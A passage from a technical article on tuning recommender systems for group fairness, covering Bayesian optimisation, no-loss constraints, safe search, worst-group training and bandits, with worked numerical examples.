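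where $\mathbf{k}$ lists the kernel values between $\alpha$ and each tested setting, $K$ holds those between the tested settings themselves, and $I$ is the identity matrix.

With a single test, this is simple arithmetic. Suppose the starting guess for average utility is 0.30, results typically stray from it by 0.10, and a live test has a standard error of 0.05. A test of one setting gives 0.38. The model then predicts:

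| Setting | Correlation with the tested one | Best guess | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested setting | 1 | 0.364 | 0.045 |
| A nearby setting | 0.5 | 0.332 | 0.089 |
| A distant setting | 0 | 0.300 | 0.100 |

The estimate for the tested setting is below 0.38 because part of the result may be luck. The result also raises the estimate for the nearby setting, although nobody has tried it. Facebook (2018) describes this as borrowing strength from nearby observations, and it makes a search with few tests possible. The borrowing also depends on $\ell$, which engineers usually estimate from the same few results. If their estimate of $\ell$ is too large, the model understates the uncertainty about untried settings.

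### Choosing the next setting to try

The most common rule for picking the next trial is expected improvement. Let $U^{\text{best}}$ be the highest average utility found so far. A new setting improves on it by $U(\alpha) - U^{\text{best}}$ if that is positive, and otherwise by nothing. Averaging over the model's uncertainty gives

$$\text{EI}(\alpha) = (\mu - U^{\text{best}})\, \Phi(z) + \sigma\, \varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu - U^{\text{best}}}{\sigma}$$

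where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the model's mean and standard deviation at $\alpha$, $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the bell curve there.

Suppose the best setting so far has a utility of 0.38. A safe candidate has a predicted utility of 0.39, give or take 0.01, and a risky one has 0.36, give or take 0.06. Their expected improvements are 0.011 and 0.015, so the rule picks the risky one, although it will probably turn out worse than the current best. If it does, the search has lost only one trial, but the users in that trial may have received worse recommendations.

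The formula assumes $U^{\text{best}}$ is known, but noise makes it impossible to know exactly. Letham and colleagues draw many plausible sets of true values for the tested settings, calculate the expected improvement for each set as if it were exact, and average the results. On four artificial test problems, each with 50 trials per search, this did better than the common shortcut of plugging in the model's best guess. The shortcut tended to propose clusters of similar settings.

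Platforms usually have limits as well as a goal. If $c_j(\alpha) \le 0$ means that a setting respects limit $j$, constrained expected improvement is

$$\text{EI}(\alpha) \times \prod_j P\bigl(c_j(\alpha) \le 0\bigr)$$

with a separate Gaussian process for each limit. If the safe candidate has a 90 percent chance of respecting the limits and the risky one 50 percent, their scores become 0.010 and 0.008, and the safe one goes first.

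Letham and colleagues used their noisy version of this rule on a live ranking system at Facebook. They tuned six parameters of the component that collects content for ranking, aiming to maximise one metric while keeping another, which tended to fall as the first rose, above a lower limit. They began with 31 settings spread evenly over the possibilities, then ran three that the method proposed. With those three, they found a setting that met the limit and beat both the baseline and the first 31. The limit applied to a metric for all users, but it could mathematically apply to a group's utility instead.

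### Searching for two goals at once

A team that does not know in advance how much average utility it would give up for more equality can search for the whole Pareto frontier, the settings that cannot be improved on one goal without getting worse on the other. Hypervolume measures how well a set of tested settings approximates that frontier. With two goals, it is the total area covered by the rectangles between each setting's scores and a fixed reference point that is poor on both goals, with overlapping parts counted once. *Differentiable Expected Hypervolume Improvement for Parallel Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2020) gives the general definition for any number of goals.

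This example uses the five settings from before, with the reference point at an average utility of 0.30 and a DER of 0.20. In hundredths, P has an average of 44 and a DER of 18.4, so its rectangle is 14 wide and 1.6 high. R has an average of 33 and a DER of 0, so its rectangle is 3 wide and 20 high. Together, the two rectangles cover an area of about 78.

Q, with an average of 38 and a DER of 2, fills much of the gap between them and adds about 82. V would add about 48. T would add nothing because its average is below the reference point.

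Before a trial, the result is uncertain, so the search uses the expected gain in area:

$$\text{EHVI}(\alpha) = E\bigl[\, \text{HV}(\text{tested settings and } \alpha) - \text{HV}(\text{tested settings}) \,\bigr]$$

A candidate that is equally likely to turn out like Q or T has an expected gain of 41. One that is certain to turn out like V has a gain of 48, so it should go first.

The reference point matters most at the ends of the frontier. With a reference DER of 0.20, and Q and R already known, P would add about 10 and V about 5. Raising the reference DER to 1 would increase P's contribution to about 490 and leave V's at about 5. A high reference DER therefore steers the search towards settings with a high average and a large gap between groups.

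The standard form also assumes exact measurements. *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (2021) points this out and extends the method to noisy measurements. Without this extension, a setting that scored well by chance in a live test could stay on the apparent frontier and make better settings seem to offer no improvement.

### The procedure of Hsu and colleagues

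Hsu and colleagues apply these tools to fairness. They treat the recommender as a closed box whose inputs are the serving weights and whose outputs are aggregate utility and DER. The search then runs as follows:

1. Try some weights, and measure aggregate utility and DER.
2. Fit Gaussian processes to the results so far.
3. Generate ten candidate settings with expected hypervolume improvement.
4. Run the candidate with the highest expected improvement in DER, add its results to the record, and return to step 2.

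They decided against a constrained search, such as maximising utility with DER below a limit. The limit would have to be set before the first trial, when nobody knows which values of DER the system can reach or how much utility it would lose in reaching them. No weights would meet a limit that is too strict, and a loose one would do little to lower DER.

Hypervolume needs objectives for which higher is better, so Hsu and colleagues reverse the sign of DER. Their text is inconsistent about the sign, and copying the procedure with the wrong one would optimise for greater inequality.

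Step 4 favours fairness over utility, whereas hypervolume alone can reflect progress on either. Step 4 may also stop working once the search has found a setting where the groups are nearly equal. DER can't fall below zero, so no candidate can then lower it by much. A Gaussian process still gives some probability to negative values, and more where its predictions are uncertain. The choice among the ten candidates would then depend largely on how uncertain the prediction for each one is.

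### Four datasets and no live platform

Hsu and colleagues tested the procedure on their four 80/20 datasets, three public and one synthetic. They ran each search 20 times, with 20 iterations per run, and compared the results with those of random search and of a search that maximised average utility alone. Their method gave a better DER on all four datasets, but on Electronics its average utility was slightly lower than that of random search.

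So the procedure can find more equal settings within a budget that is realistic for a large platform, and it usually lost little enough utility that it still matched or beat random search. I would not conclude much more from the comparison.

Twenty random tries are a reasonable search when there are few weights to set, because they have an 88 percent chance of including at least one of the best tenth of settings. Beating them on DER is a real but modest achievement. The utility-only search ignores DER, so it would be surprising if it had done better on that measure. Neither comparison shows whether optimising hypervolume works better than a constrained search.

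The data also limit the result. The researchers simulated the groups' preferences and reversed some of the labels, so they partly created the conflict between the groups. On a live platform, preferences would come from surveys, every measurement would be noisy, and 20 week-long iterations would take almost five months. Engineers would probably have retrained the scoring models by then, and *AgenticRecTune* notes that any change to the models makes the old settings obsolete.

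The comparisons are between search methods, not with a setting already in use, so they do not show whether the minority gained or lost. With two groups, a reader who knows which one is ahead can still work out each group's utility from the average and DER. For P, the square root of 0.184 is 0.429, so the majority has 1.429 / 0.571 = 2.5 times the minority's utility. With an average of 0.44, the minority's utility is then 0.20. These values are only approximate because the reported figures are averages over 20 runs.

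A more basic problem is that the frontier can include a setting that is worse for everybody than another setting on it. Of the five settings, P, Q, V and R are on the frontier for average utility and DER. Including the average removes T, but R stays because its DER is 0 and V's is 0.001, even though both groups are better off under V.

### A search with a no-loss constraint

A platform could instead model each group's utility directly and search for the weights that give the highest average without leaving any group worse off. Each part of this approach is standard, but there seems to be no published test of the full approach on a recommender, so the following figures only illustrate how it would behave.

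Let $D_g(\alpha) = U_g(\alpha) - U_g(\alpha^0)$ be the change in group $g$'s utility from the baseline. An A/B test estimates it by comparing the group's members in the two arms. The platform fits a Gaussian process to each group's changes, with mean $\mu_g$, and looks for

$$\max_\alpha \sum_g p_g\, \mu_g(\alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P\bigl(D_g(\alpha) \ge 0 \text{ for every } g\bigr) \ge 1 - \delta$$

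where $\delta$ is the accepted risk that some group loses, for example 5 percent.

The usual formula for constrained expected improvement doesn't quite fit, because it multiplies probabilities as if the goal and the limits were independent. Here the goal is a weighted sum of the same group changes that the limits restrict. The platform can avoid the problem by scoring a candidate with

$$E\Bigl[ \max\Bigl\{ \sum_g p_g D_g(\alpha) - b,\; 0 \Bigr\} \times \mathbf{1}\{ D_g(\alpha) \ge 0 \text{ for every } g \} \Bigr]$$

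where $b$ is the best average gain among settings that meet the constraint so far, and the last factor is 1 if no group loses and 0 otherwise. A computer can estimate this by drawing many plausible sets of group changes from the models and averaging the results.

Suppose the trials have estimated the effects of four settings correctly, with a standard error of 0.02 for the minority and 0.01 for the majority:

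| Setting | Average gain | Minority's change | Probability that the minority does not lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.140 | −0.10 | almost 0 |
| Q | 0.080 | 0 | 50% |
| V | 0.056 | +0.04 | 97.7% |
| R | 0.030 | +0.03 | 93.3% |

The majority almost certainly gains in all four. With a 5 percent risk limit, only V passes. Q meets the no-loss condition exactly, but more data would not help it pass reliably. An estimate of a zero change is as likely to fall below zero as above it, so in practice the constraint requires a clear gain for every group. To accept Q with this much data, the platform would have to tolerate a possible loss of 0.033, or 11 percent of the minority's utility.

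When a team requires evidence of no loss, a small group's wide margin of error blocks good changes, whereas in ordinary testing, which looks for significant losses, it lets harmful changes through. If the minority made up 5 percent of users instead of 20, its standard error would be about twice as large, V's probability would fall to 84 percent, and the platform would stay at the baseline. The problem gets worse with more groups. If ten groups each have a 97.7 percent chance of not losing and their errors are independent, the chance that none of them loses is only 79 percent.

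A larger test would help, as would enrolling a larger share of the minority. But enrolling a larger share would expose more of its members to the risk of a bad trial, and assigning people to tests by sex or race brings back the legal problem of disparate treatment.

Testing many settings, like testing many groups, also makes lucky results more likely, so a setting that slightly harms the minority may eventually pass. A well-chosen Gaussian process reduces this risk by pulling isolated good results towards their neighbours, but the safest check is to test the winning setting again on new users.

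That check matters even more if the winner becomes the next baseline. *AutoLR* (2026) describes an automated research system for recommenders that promoted some changes because of noise. Those changes shifted the baseline for later experiments, and the apparent progress could not always be reproduced. Small losses to a group could build up in the same way. If ten launches each made the minority 1 percent worse off and nobody detected it, the minority would end up almost 10 percent worse off. In *AutoLR*, people decide on live tests and full launches.

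### Recent tuning systems and their limits

Newer systems search under similar limits. *AgenticRecTune* maximises its main metrics while keeping each secondary metric at or above a baseline, and it uses language models instead of a Gaussian process to propose settings. At the ranking stage, it raised two engagement metrics by 0.62 and 0.19 percent. Replacing the secondary metrics with group utilities would turn its limits into the no-loss condition, but the published results are not broken down by user group.

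Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A/B Agent*, describe a system at Kuaishou that also learns from successive live tests. It raised the value of shopping-cart sales by 4.829 percent, and every protected metric rose too. It scores a finished test as

$$\sum_{j} w_j\, \rho_j \Delta y_j \;-\; \lambda \sum_{k} w_k \max(0,\, -\rho_k \Delta y_k)$$

where the first sum covers the main metrics and the second the protected ones. $\Delta y$ is the measured change, $w$ is a metric's importance, $\lambda$ is the penalty for losses, and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, expresses confidence in the measurement.

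This would be a poor way to protect small groups. If the minority's utility appeared to fall by 8 percent and the confidence weight were 0.25, the score would count a loss of only 2 percent. A group's apparent losses would count for less when the platform had less data on that group. A large enough gain on the main metrics could also outweigh the penalty.

*Uncertain Multi-Objective Recommendation via Orthogonal Meta-Learning Enhanced Bayesian Optimization* (2025) uses Bayesian optimisation to find separate weights for each group of users. Where a platform may lawfully separate the groups, this removes the conflict over shared weights, but it does not help where everyone must have the same weights.

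### Harm to users during the search

A constrained search protects only the people who use the final setting. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) contrasts it with safe Bayesian optimisation, in which every trial must respect the limits with high probability. During a trial of P on a job site, minority members would lose a third of their utility, and someone might miss a good job. Facebook's first 31 settings also went live before the model had any results to learn from.

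A safe search starts from settings known to be acceptable and tries a new one only if even a pessimistic prediction for it respects the limits. For groups, the rule would be

$$\mu_g(\alpha) - \beta\, \sigma_g(\alpha) \ge -\omega \quad \text{for every group } g$$

where $\sigma_g$ is the model's standard deviation, $\beta$ sets the degree of caution, and $\omega$ is the loss the platform will tolerate.

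With $\omega = 0$ the search could never begin. The change is zero at the baseline by definition. Before any trials, the best guess everywhere else is also zero, but it is uncertain, so the pessimistic prediction there is a loss. The search therefore needs some tolerance, which determines how far from the baseline the first trial can be. With the kernel from before, a typical variation of 0.10, $\beta = 2$ and $\omega = 0.03$, that distance is at most 11 percent of $\ell$.

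Small steps can also leave the search stuck. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) explains that a safe search finds the best setting it can reach through safe steps, so it may never get far from a badly chosen start. If every route from the baseline to V passes through settings that hurt the minority, the search will not find V. The protection also depends on the model's accuracy. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) cites work in which safe searches broke their limits because the Gaussian process had the wrong parameters.

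One approach is to make the search more or less cautious depending on how often its earlier choices failed. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) tests this by recommending films to one user at a time, starting with a film the user had rated 4 out of 5. The experimenter sets a minimum rating and how often recommendations may fall below it.

*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) comes closer to the no-loss condition. Its method requires each trial to do no more than $\omega$ worse than an established policy would have done, but allows a small share of trials to break this limit. The experimenter sets the size of that share. In the paper's example, doctors try a new blood-pressure drug on one patient after another and cannot see how each patient would have fared on the standard drug.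 The method uses earlier data to calculate an upper bound on that unseen outcome and compares the new result with the bound. In experiments with a chemical reaction simulator and MovieLens, the share of trials that broke the limit stayed within the allowed level.

An A/B test has an advantage here because its control arm shows how each group fares under the baseline. But the guarantee from Avery and colleagues covers all trials together, not each group separately. If each trial concerns one person and 5 percent of trials may fail, all the failures could fall on a minority that makes up 20 percent of users, affecting a quarter of its members. To prevent this, a platform would need a separate limit on failures for each group.

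Offline estimates can rule out some bad settings before anyone sees them. YouTube's *ACT* system shows random pairs of videos in prominent positions for a small share of requests and records what viewers do. It evaluates new weights by averaging the outcomes for the video in each pair that those weights would rank higher. Across 100 past A/B tests, these estimates correlated at 0.82 with the live changes in one metric. Using only the pairs shown to a group's members would give an estimate for that group, and the same pairs could be reused to evaluate thousands of settings.

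The random pairs also worsen viewers' experience, and a small group supplies few of them. Live tests are still necessary even with the estimates. When YouTube deliberately used a model that lowered one metric by 13.40 percent, *ACT* still left a drop of 2.25 percent.

### Who picks the point on the frontier

Optimising for two goals usually produces several candidate settings, and someone has to choose one. Letham and colleagues write that when the choice will have lasting effects, teams often prefer to make it by hand, weighing the goals, limits and uncertainty. A team judged by average utility could choose P from Hsu and colleagues' frontier and correctly say that no other setting beats it on both goals.

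Penalising inequality in the objective makes the choice explicit but hardly easier. Suppose the team maximises average utility minus $\lambda$ times DER. It will choose P if $\lambda$ is below 0.37, Q between 0.37 and 1.2, V between 1.2 and 32, and R above that. Few managers could say whether their $\lambda$ is 0.3 or 1.3, but the minority's utility is 0.20 at the first value and 0.34 at the second.

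A frontier drawn in group utilities is easier to read. It shows that P lowers each minority member's utility by 0.10 and raises each majority member's by 0.20, and it leaves out R because V is better for both groups. The platform can also put the reference point at the baseline, so that a setting covers an area only if both groups gain. V then covers 0.06 × 0.04 = 0.0024, R covers 0.0009, and P and Q cover nothing.

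For a single setting, this area is the product of the two gains, which John Nash proposed maximising in bargaining problems in 1950. Doubling the minority's utilities would double every area and leave their order unchanged, so the choice of units doesn't matter. But the product gives a small group as much influence as a large one, which some people will object to.

The tolerated loss $\omega$ and the accepted risk $\delta$ should also be fixed before the first trial, preferably by people who are not responsible for the average. Otherwise, the team that runs the search could set them after seeing the results and choose values that let its preferred weights pass.

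## Methods that protect the worst-served group during learning

Searching for better weights means evaluating each setting on the site's current users, and badly served people may already have left. Suppose the job site runs setting P, which gives the majority 0.50 and the minority 0.20. With 80 majority users and 20 minority users, the average is 0.44. If half of the minority leaves and everyone else stays, the average over the remaining 90 users rises by 6 percent to 0.467, although nobody's recommendations have improved.

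When people leave a recommender system, they stop adding to its logs, so the next round of training gives their group less weight and the system may serve that group even worse. Several methods counter this by giving more weight during training to whoever is worst served. Most of them don't compare results with a baseline, so they can improve service for one group by making it worse for another.

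### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled this feedback. (One of them, Hongseok Namkoong, later worked with Hsu on system-level fairness.) In their model, the expected number of users in group $g$ changes from one round to the next according to

$$N_g^{t+1} = N_g^{t}\; r(L_g^{t}) + b_g$$

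where $L_g^t$ is the group's loss, meaning how badly the system serves it on average, $r$ is the share of users who stay at that level of loss, and $b_g$ is the number of newcomers. After each round, the platform retrains on whoever is there.

One of their examples places two groups at −1 and +1 on a line, because they want opposite things. The system must choose a single point for everyone, and a user's loss is the squared distance from it. The point that minimises the average loss is the average position of the current users, so it lies closer to the larger group. The share of users who stay is $e^{-L}$. Suppose group A starts with 1,800 users and group B with 1,200, and each gains 1,000 newcomers per round:

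| Round | Users in A | Users in B | Loss of A | Loss of B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,800 | 1,200 | 0.64 | 1.44 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 2,893 | 1,170 | 0.33 | 2.03 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 6,012 | 1,064 | 0.09 | 2.89 | 0.51 |

The average loss falls by almost half while group B's loss doubles. This can happen even if the groups start out the same size. Both then have a loss of 1, but any small difference in size grows by about 10 percent a round, so a chance difference is enough to start the process.

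*Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 410 million interactions on a commercial music service and counted listeners as having left after 30 days without activity. Close to half of those who mostly chose niche music left, compared with a quarter of those who mostly chose popular music. This fits the theory but does not prove it, because people with niche tastes may leave for other reasons, such as gaps in the catalogue.

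In their mathematical model, niche users disappear once the majority's share passes a threshold. The threshold depends on how easily the system can tell the two kinds of user apart, and it can change. In one simulation with two equally large classes, the threshold was 0.53 at first, and the system was on course to keep both. The threshold then fell to 0.49 and the niche users left, so an early check would have wrongly suggested that they would stay. If the two kinds of user are different enough, both stay. Better data about users can therefore solve the problem in this model, but not on the two-ad site, where the groups have identical features.

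Users can also use a platform less without leaving it. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment that removed personalisation from people's feeds. The users who had previously seen the most toxic content viewed 23 percent fewer posts, the largest drop of any group. They mostly spent less time on the platform rather than logging in less often than others did. Spending less time with toxic posts may not have made them worse off, but a platform that counts only departures would miss the change, and these users would still make up a smaller share of the training data.

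Logs can be misleading even if nobody withdraws, because they record only what the system showed. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Fairness of Randomized Trials for Recommendation with Heterogeneous Demographics*, simulated five users and five items. A policy trained on logged clicks received 2,916 clicks, compared with 2,484 for random recommendations. But the two worst-served users accounted for only 14 percent of clicks under the trained policy (about 410), compared with 36 percent under random recommendations (about 890). Engineers often correct such logs with a small random trial. The paper shows that this correction can be wrong for the least favoured group when it relies on one average for all users, because that group's click rate may be far from the average.

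### Training for the group with the largest loss

Worst-group training turns the worst-off rule into an objective for a learning algorithm:

$$\min_{\theta}\, \max_{g}\; L_g(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for whatever the training can change. The technical name is group distributionally robust optimisation, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) still states it in this form. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, give a procedure for solving it:

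1. Give each group a weight $w_g$ equal to its share of users.
2. Find the model with the lowest weighted loss, $\sum_g w_g L_g(\theta)$.
3. Multiply each weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $\eta$ is the step size, so that groups with large losses gain influence. Return to step 2.

The final system picks at random among all the models found along the way.

On the two-ad site, let a group's loss be 1 minus its utility, and let the step size be 1. The weights start at 0.8 for the majority and 0.2 for the minority, which gives ad A a weighted loss of 0.56 and ad B one of 0.70, so the procedure picks ad A. Under ad A the minority's loss is 0.8 and the majority's is 0.5, so the minority's weight relative to the majority's grows by 35 percent a round. From the eighth round on, ad B has the lower weighted loss. Both groups have a loss of 0.7 under ad B, so their relative weights stop changing and the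 procedure keeps picking ad B.

If the site showed ad A before, the minority's utility rose from 0.20 to 0.30 and the majority's fell from 0.50 to 0.30. The procedure achieved its objective, but every majority member lost 40 percent of their utility. The minority can also be the group that loses. If the majority starts at 0.30 and the minority at 0.40, worst-group training would select a setting that gives both groups 0.34.

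Diana and colleagues prove that the result is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible after

$$T = \frac{\ln K}{2\epsilon^2}$$

rounds, where $K$ is the number of groups, provided that step 2 always finds the best model. For two groups and an error of 0.01, that is about 3,500 rounds, each of which requires training a model from start to finish. This may be feasible for a small model trained on logs, but not for serving weights that need a week-long live test each time. A platform would have to estimate each group's loss offline, for example from random pairs of items like those YouTube collects. The proof also concerns losses on the training data. How well these match the losses of new users depends mainly on how much data the smallest group supplies.

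Under this method, no group does worse than it would under a model that gives every group the same loss. The method also allows groups to overlap. Only training requires group labels, so the platform does not need to know a visitor's group when it serves them.

A relaxed version minimises the average loss while keeping every group's loss below a cap $\gamma$. Step 2 then uses the weights $p_g + w_g$, where $p_g$ is the group's share of users and $w_g$ starts at zero, and step 3 becomes

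$$w_g \leftarrow \max\bigl(w_g + \eta\,(L_g - \gamma),\; 0\bigr)$$

A group gains extra weight while it is above the cap and loses that weight while it is below. Diana and colleagues prove that this version also converges, but their bound for two groups and an error of 0.01 is about 250 billion rounds, which doesn't help estimate how long the procedure takes in practice.

A single loss cap $\gamma$ for all groups can still leave a group worse off than under the baseline. Among the five settings compared earlier, a cap that keeps every group's utility at 0.30 or above leads to Q. If V is already live, moving to Q would satisfy the cap but hurt the minority. Replacing $\gamma$ with each group's own loss under the baseline would rule this out. The update would then add weight to any group whose loss exceeds its baseline, even if that group is better off than the others.

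### Protecting groups without labels

Hashimoto and colleagues wanted to protect minorities that the platform cannot identify. Their method minimises the worst average loss over every population that differs from the present one by at most a set amount. If the smallest group makes up at least a known share of users, the platform can set that amount large enough to cover every group. In practice, training minimises

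$$C\, \sqrt{E\bigl[\max(\ell - \eta,\, 0)^2\bigr]} + \eta$$

where $\ell$ is one person's loss, $\eta$ is now a threshold that engineers find by search, and $C$ grows as the assumed smallest share shrinks. Losses below the threshold don't count, and larger ones count by the square of the excess. With a threshold of 0.4, a loss of 0.8 has 16 times the effect of a loss of 0.5. Each training step therefore concentrates on the people who are served worst, whoever they are.

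The researchers tried this on a text autocomplete system. They asked crowd workers to type tweets written in either African-American English or Standard American English, with suggestions from an ordinary or a robust model, and collected 1,000 responses. For the African-American English tweets, the robust model raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of workers willing to keep using the system from 70 to 85 percent. Both figures fell slightly for the Standard American English tweets. The result is encouraging, but workers only said whether they would keep using the system, and the researchers simulated how the two groups would then grow or shrink.

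The majority's loss can rise much more. In another example from the same paper, 90 percent of users are at −1 and 10 percent are at +1, and each user's loss is their distance from the chosen point. Ordinary training chooses a point near −1, which gives the majority almost no loss and the minority a loss of about 2. The robust method chooses a point near 0, which gives both groups a loss of about 1. The average loss rises from about 0.2 to about 1.

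Retention can also fall. If the system in the earlier table had stayed at the midpoint in every round, each group would have settled at about 1,582 users. Compared with round 20 of the table, group B would have about 520 more users and group A about 4,430 fewer. Attrition is therefore a reason to consider the majority's losses as well as to protect the minority.

The users with the largest losses may be majority members with erratic tastes, or fake accounts whose behaviour no model could predict, rather than members of a neglected group. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could create high losses that look like those of a minority. They also consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans or admissions, because the people it protects may not be those who have historically faced discrimination.

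### Between the average and the worst group

Worst-group training depends entirely on the group with the largest measured loss, which may be a small group with a noisy estimate. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure of the average outcome in the worst cases, is less sensitive to a single group. Applied to $G$ groups, it averages over the worst-served fraction $q$ of them:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\tau}\;\; \tau + \frac{1}{qG} \sum_{g=1}^{G} \max\bigl(L_g(\theta) - \tau,\; 0\bigr)$$

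The optimiser adjusts the cut-off $\tau$ together with the recommendations, and only groups with losses above the cut-off affect the next step. These groups count equally, whatever their size. If five groups have losses of 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, and $q$ is 40 percent, the objective is 0.30, the average of the two largest losses. When $q$ is 100 percent, the objective is the average over all groups, and when $q$ is small enough, it is the worst group's loss.

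*Equity by Design?* (Seputis, Timans and Verma, 2026) uses CVaR to re-rank items in markets where both buyers and sellers matter. The paper defines a user's loss as the share of predicted relevance the user misses compared with the best list the system could have shown. In offline tests on film ratings, Amazon reviews and synthetic data, CVaR narrowed the differences between groups more than maximising the average or protecting the worst-off individual did, and overall utility remained competitive.

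In their comparison of optimisation methods, CVaR covered the worst 5 percent of groups. The Amazon data had 18 groups, so 5 percent was less than one group, and the objective was the largest group loss. A platform with few groups needs a much larger fraction for CVaR to differ from worst-group training.

CVaR doesn't enforce the no-loss condition either. In the five-group example, the best-served group's loss could rise from 0.05 to 0.19 without changing the objective, because the group would still not be among the two worst.

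Concave welfare functions include every group but give less weight to gains for well-served people. Training maximises $\sum_g p_g\, \varphi(U_g)$, where $\varphi$ is a function that rises more and more slowly, such as the logarithm. Each training step weights each member of group $g$ by the slope of $\varphi$ at the group's current utility, improves the weighted average, and recalculates the weights. With the logarithm, the slope is $1/U_g$, so under setting P a gain for a minority member counts 2.5 times as much as an equal gain for a majority member.

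Logarithmic welfare may not be enough to protect the minority. It rises from −1.204 at the earlier baseline, where both groups have 0.30, to −0.876 under P, because the majority's gain outweighs the minority's fall to 0.20. P also scores higher than Q and V. The Atkinson-adjusted welfare that LinkedIn's researchers use belongs to the same family and has the same weakness.

Generalised Gini functions attach the weights to ranks. They sort the groups from worst to best and maximise

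$$v_1 U_{(1)} + v_2 U_{(2)} + \dots + v_G U_{(G)}, \qquad v_1 \ge v_2 \ge \dots \ge v_G$$

where $U_{(1)}$ is the lowest group utility. Virginie Do and Nicolas Usunier brought this approach to rankings in 2022. Giving the whole weight to $U_{(1)}$ produces the worst-group rule, and spreading it equally over the worst few groups produces CVaR. The algorithm sorts the groups, improves the weighted sum and sorts again. When two groups change places their weights jump, so engineers usually have to smooth the objective.

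With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, V scores 0.348, Q 0.340, R 0.330, P 0.320 and the baseline 0.300. V scores highest, but P still scores above the baseline, so a site choosing only between those two would launch P unless the worse-off group had more than two thirds of the weight.

### Learning while serving

A bandit algorithm learns from live visits instead of a fixed log. At each visit it must either use the option that looks best so far or explore, meaning try one it knows less about. A common rule, called UCB for "upper confidence bound", picks the item with the highest

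$$\hat{v}_j + V \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_j}}$$

where $\hat{v}_j$ is the item's average result so far, $V$ is the highest possible result, $t$ is the number of visits, and $n_j$ is how often the system has shown the item. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty that shrinks as the item gets more tries. Researchers judge a bandit by its regret, the total benefit lost compared with always choosing the best option.

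A platform can make a bandit consider two groups by subtracting a penalty for the gap between their rewards, so that it maximises

$$\bar{U} - \lambda\, |U_1 - U_0|$$

where $\bar{U}$ is the average utility and $\lambda$ the size of the penalty. On the five settings, this selects P if $\lambda$ is below 0.3, V between 0.3 and 1.3, and R above that, although both groups prefer V to R. The formula contains no baseline, so it cannot by itself prevent a loss. The bandit also has to estimate the gap as it goes along, and early in the process much of the apparent gap for a small group will be noise.

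Conservative bandits do use a baseline. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) requires that the algorithm's performance never fall more than a set fraction below that of the company's present strategy. In cumulative form, the constraint is

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} U_s \;\ge\; (1 - \varepsilon) \sum_{s=1}^{t} U_s^{0} \quad \text{for every } t$$

where $U_s$ is the expected benefit of the choice at visit $s$, $U_s^0$ is what the present strategy would have delivered, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated shortfall. Before each visit, the algorithm checks whether the constraint would still hold if the new choice turned out badly. If not, it uses the present strategy. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) explains that each use of the present strategy adds to a budget that can later pay for exploration. With a tolerance of 5 percent and a constant baseline, 1,000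 visits can include 50 that yield nothing.

The constraint applies to all users together, so, as in a safe search, all the failures could fall on the minority. It also allows a permanent loss, because moving from the earlier baseline to P raises the average even though the minority stays a third below its old level. To prevent this, the platform would need a separate budget for each group, counted over that group's own visits. If the minority accounts for 200 of the 1,000 visits, its budget would allow only 10 failures, and the algorithm would learn about the minority slowly.

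Even with separate budgets, later gains could offset earlier losses, which doesn't help someone who has already left. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a similar problem in systems whose choices affect what happens later, where a bad choice can lead to a situation from which even the baseline strategy recovers poorly. The paper concludes that such systems need extra caution, and that a guarantee of never performing worse than the baseline is desirable but impossible.

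Exploration lowers utility for the users it is tried on, and the way of assigning trials that minimises the total loss may be unfair. Suppose a job site needs 1,000 trials to learn about a new type of posting, and each trial lowers a nurse's utility by 0.01 and an engineer's by 0.05, because the engineers' current recommendations are better. The total loss is 10 if every trial is run on nurses and 30 if the trials are divided equally between the two groups. An algorithm that minimises total regret will therefore experiment only on the nurses, and the engineers will benefit from the results without losing any utility to the trials.

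*Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) finds that this pattern is general. Algorithms with the lowest possible regret explore on the people who lose the least reward from it, which disadvantages their groups. In the simplest setting, every group still does at least as well as it would by learning only from its own members, but when users differ in their features, a group may do worse. The paper treats dividing this burden among groups as a bargaining problem. It compares each group's outcome with what the group could achieve by learning alone, which may be better or worse than what the live system gives it now.

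### People who belong to several groups

Giving each group its own budget or bandit is simple when everyone belongs to exactly one group. Nine overlapping groups can produce 512 combinations, many of them rare. In *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups*, Ling and Ziani (2026) study how a system can learn what people in each combination want.

If a recommender system knows nothing about the current user, it must show everyone the same list. Suppose the list has room for one item, two thirds of users value only item A, and the other third value only item B. The system then loses a third of the possible benefit on average, however long it learns. This example overstates the problem for a real platform, which has a person's history even when it has no group labels.

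Their safest algorithm, Intersection-Fitting, runs a separate UCB bandit for each combination. For a combination with a share $a$ of the visits, they prove that regret after $T$ visits is at most

$$V \left[\, 4 \sqrt{2\, n K\, a\, T \ln(2T)} + 2nK \,\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of items and $K$ is the number shown at a time. Because regret grows more slowly than the number of visits, the average loss per visit tends to zero. But the guarantee is weak for rare combinations. With 15 items, one recommendation at a time and 200,000 visits, any combination with less than about 3 percent of the visits could lose everything at every visit without exceeding the bound.

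Part of this difficulty is unavoidable. Ling and Ziani also prove that for any algorithm there are cases in which a group's regret is at least proportional to the square root of its number of visits. A group with a sixteenth as many visits as another can therefore have a minimum loss per visit four times as large.

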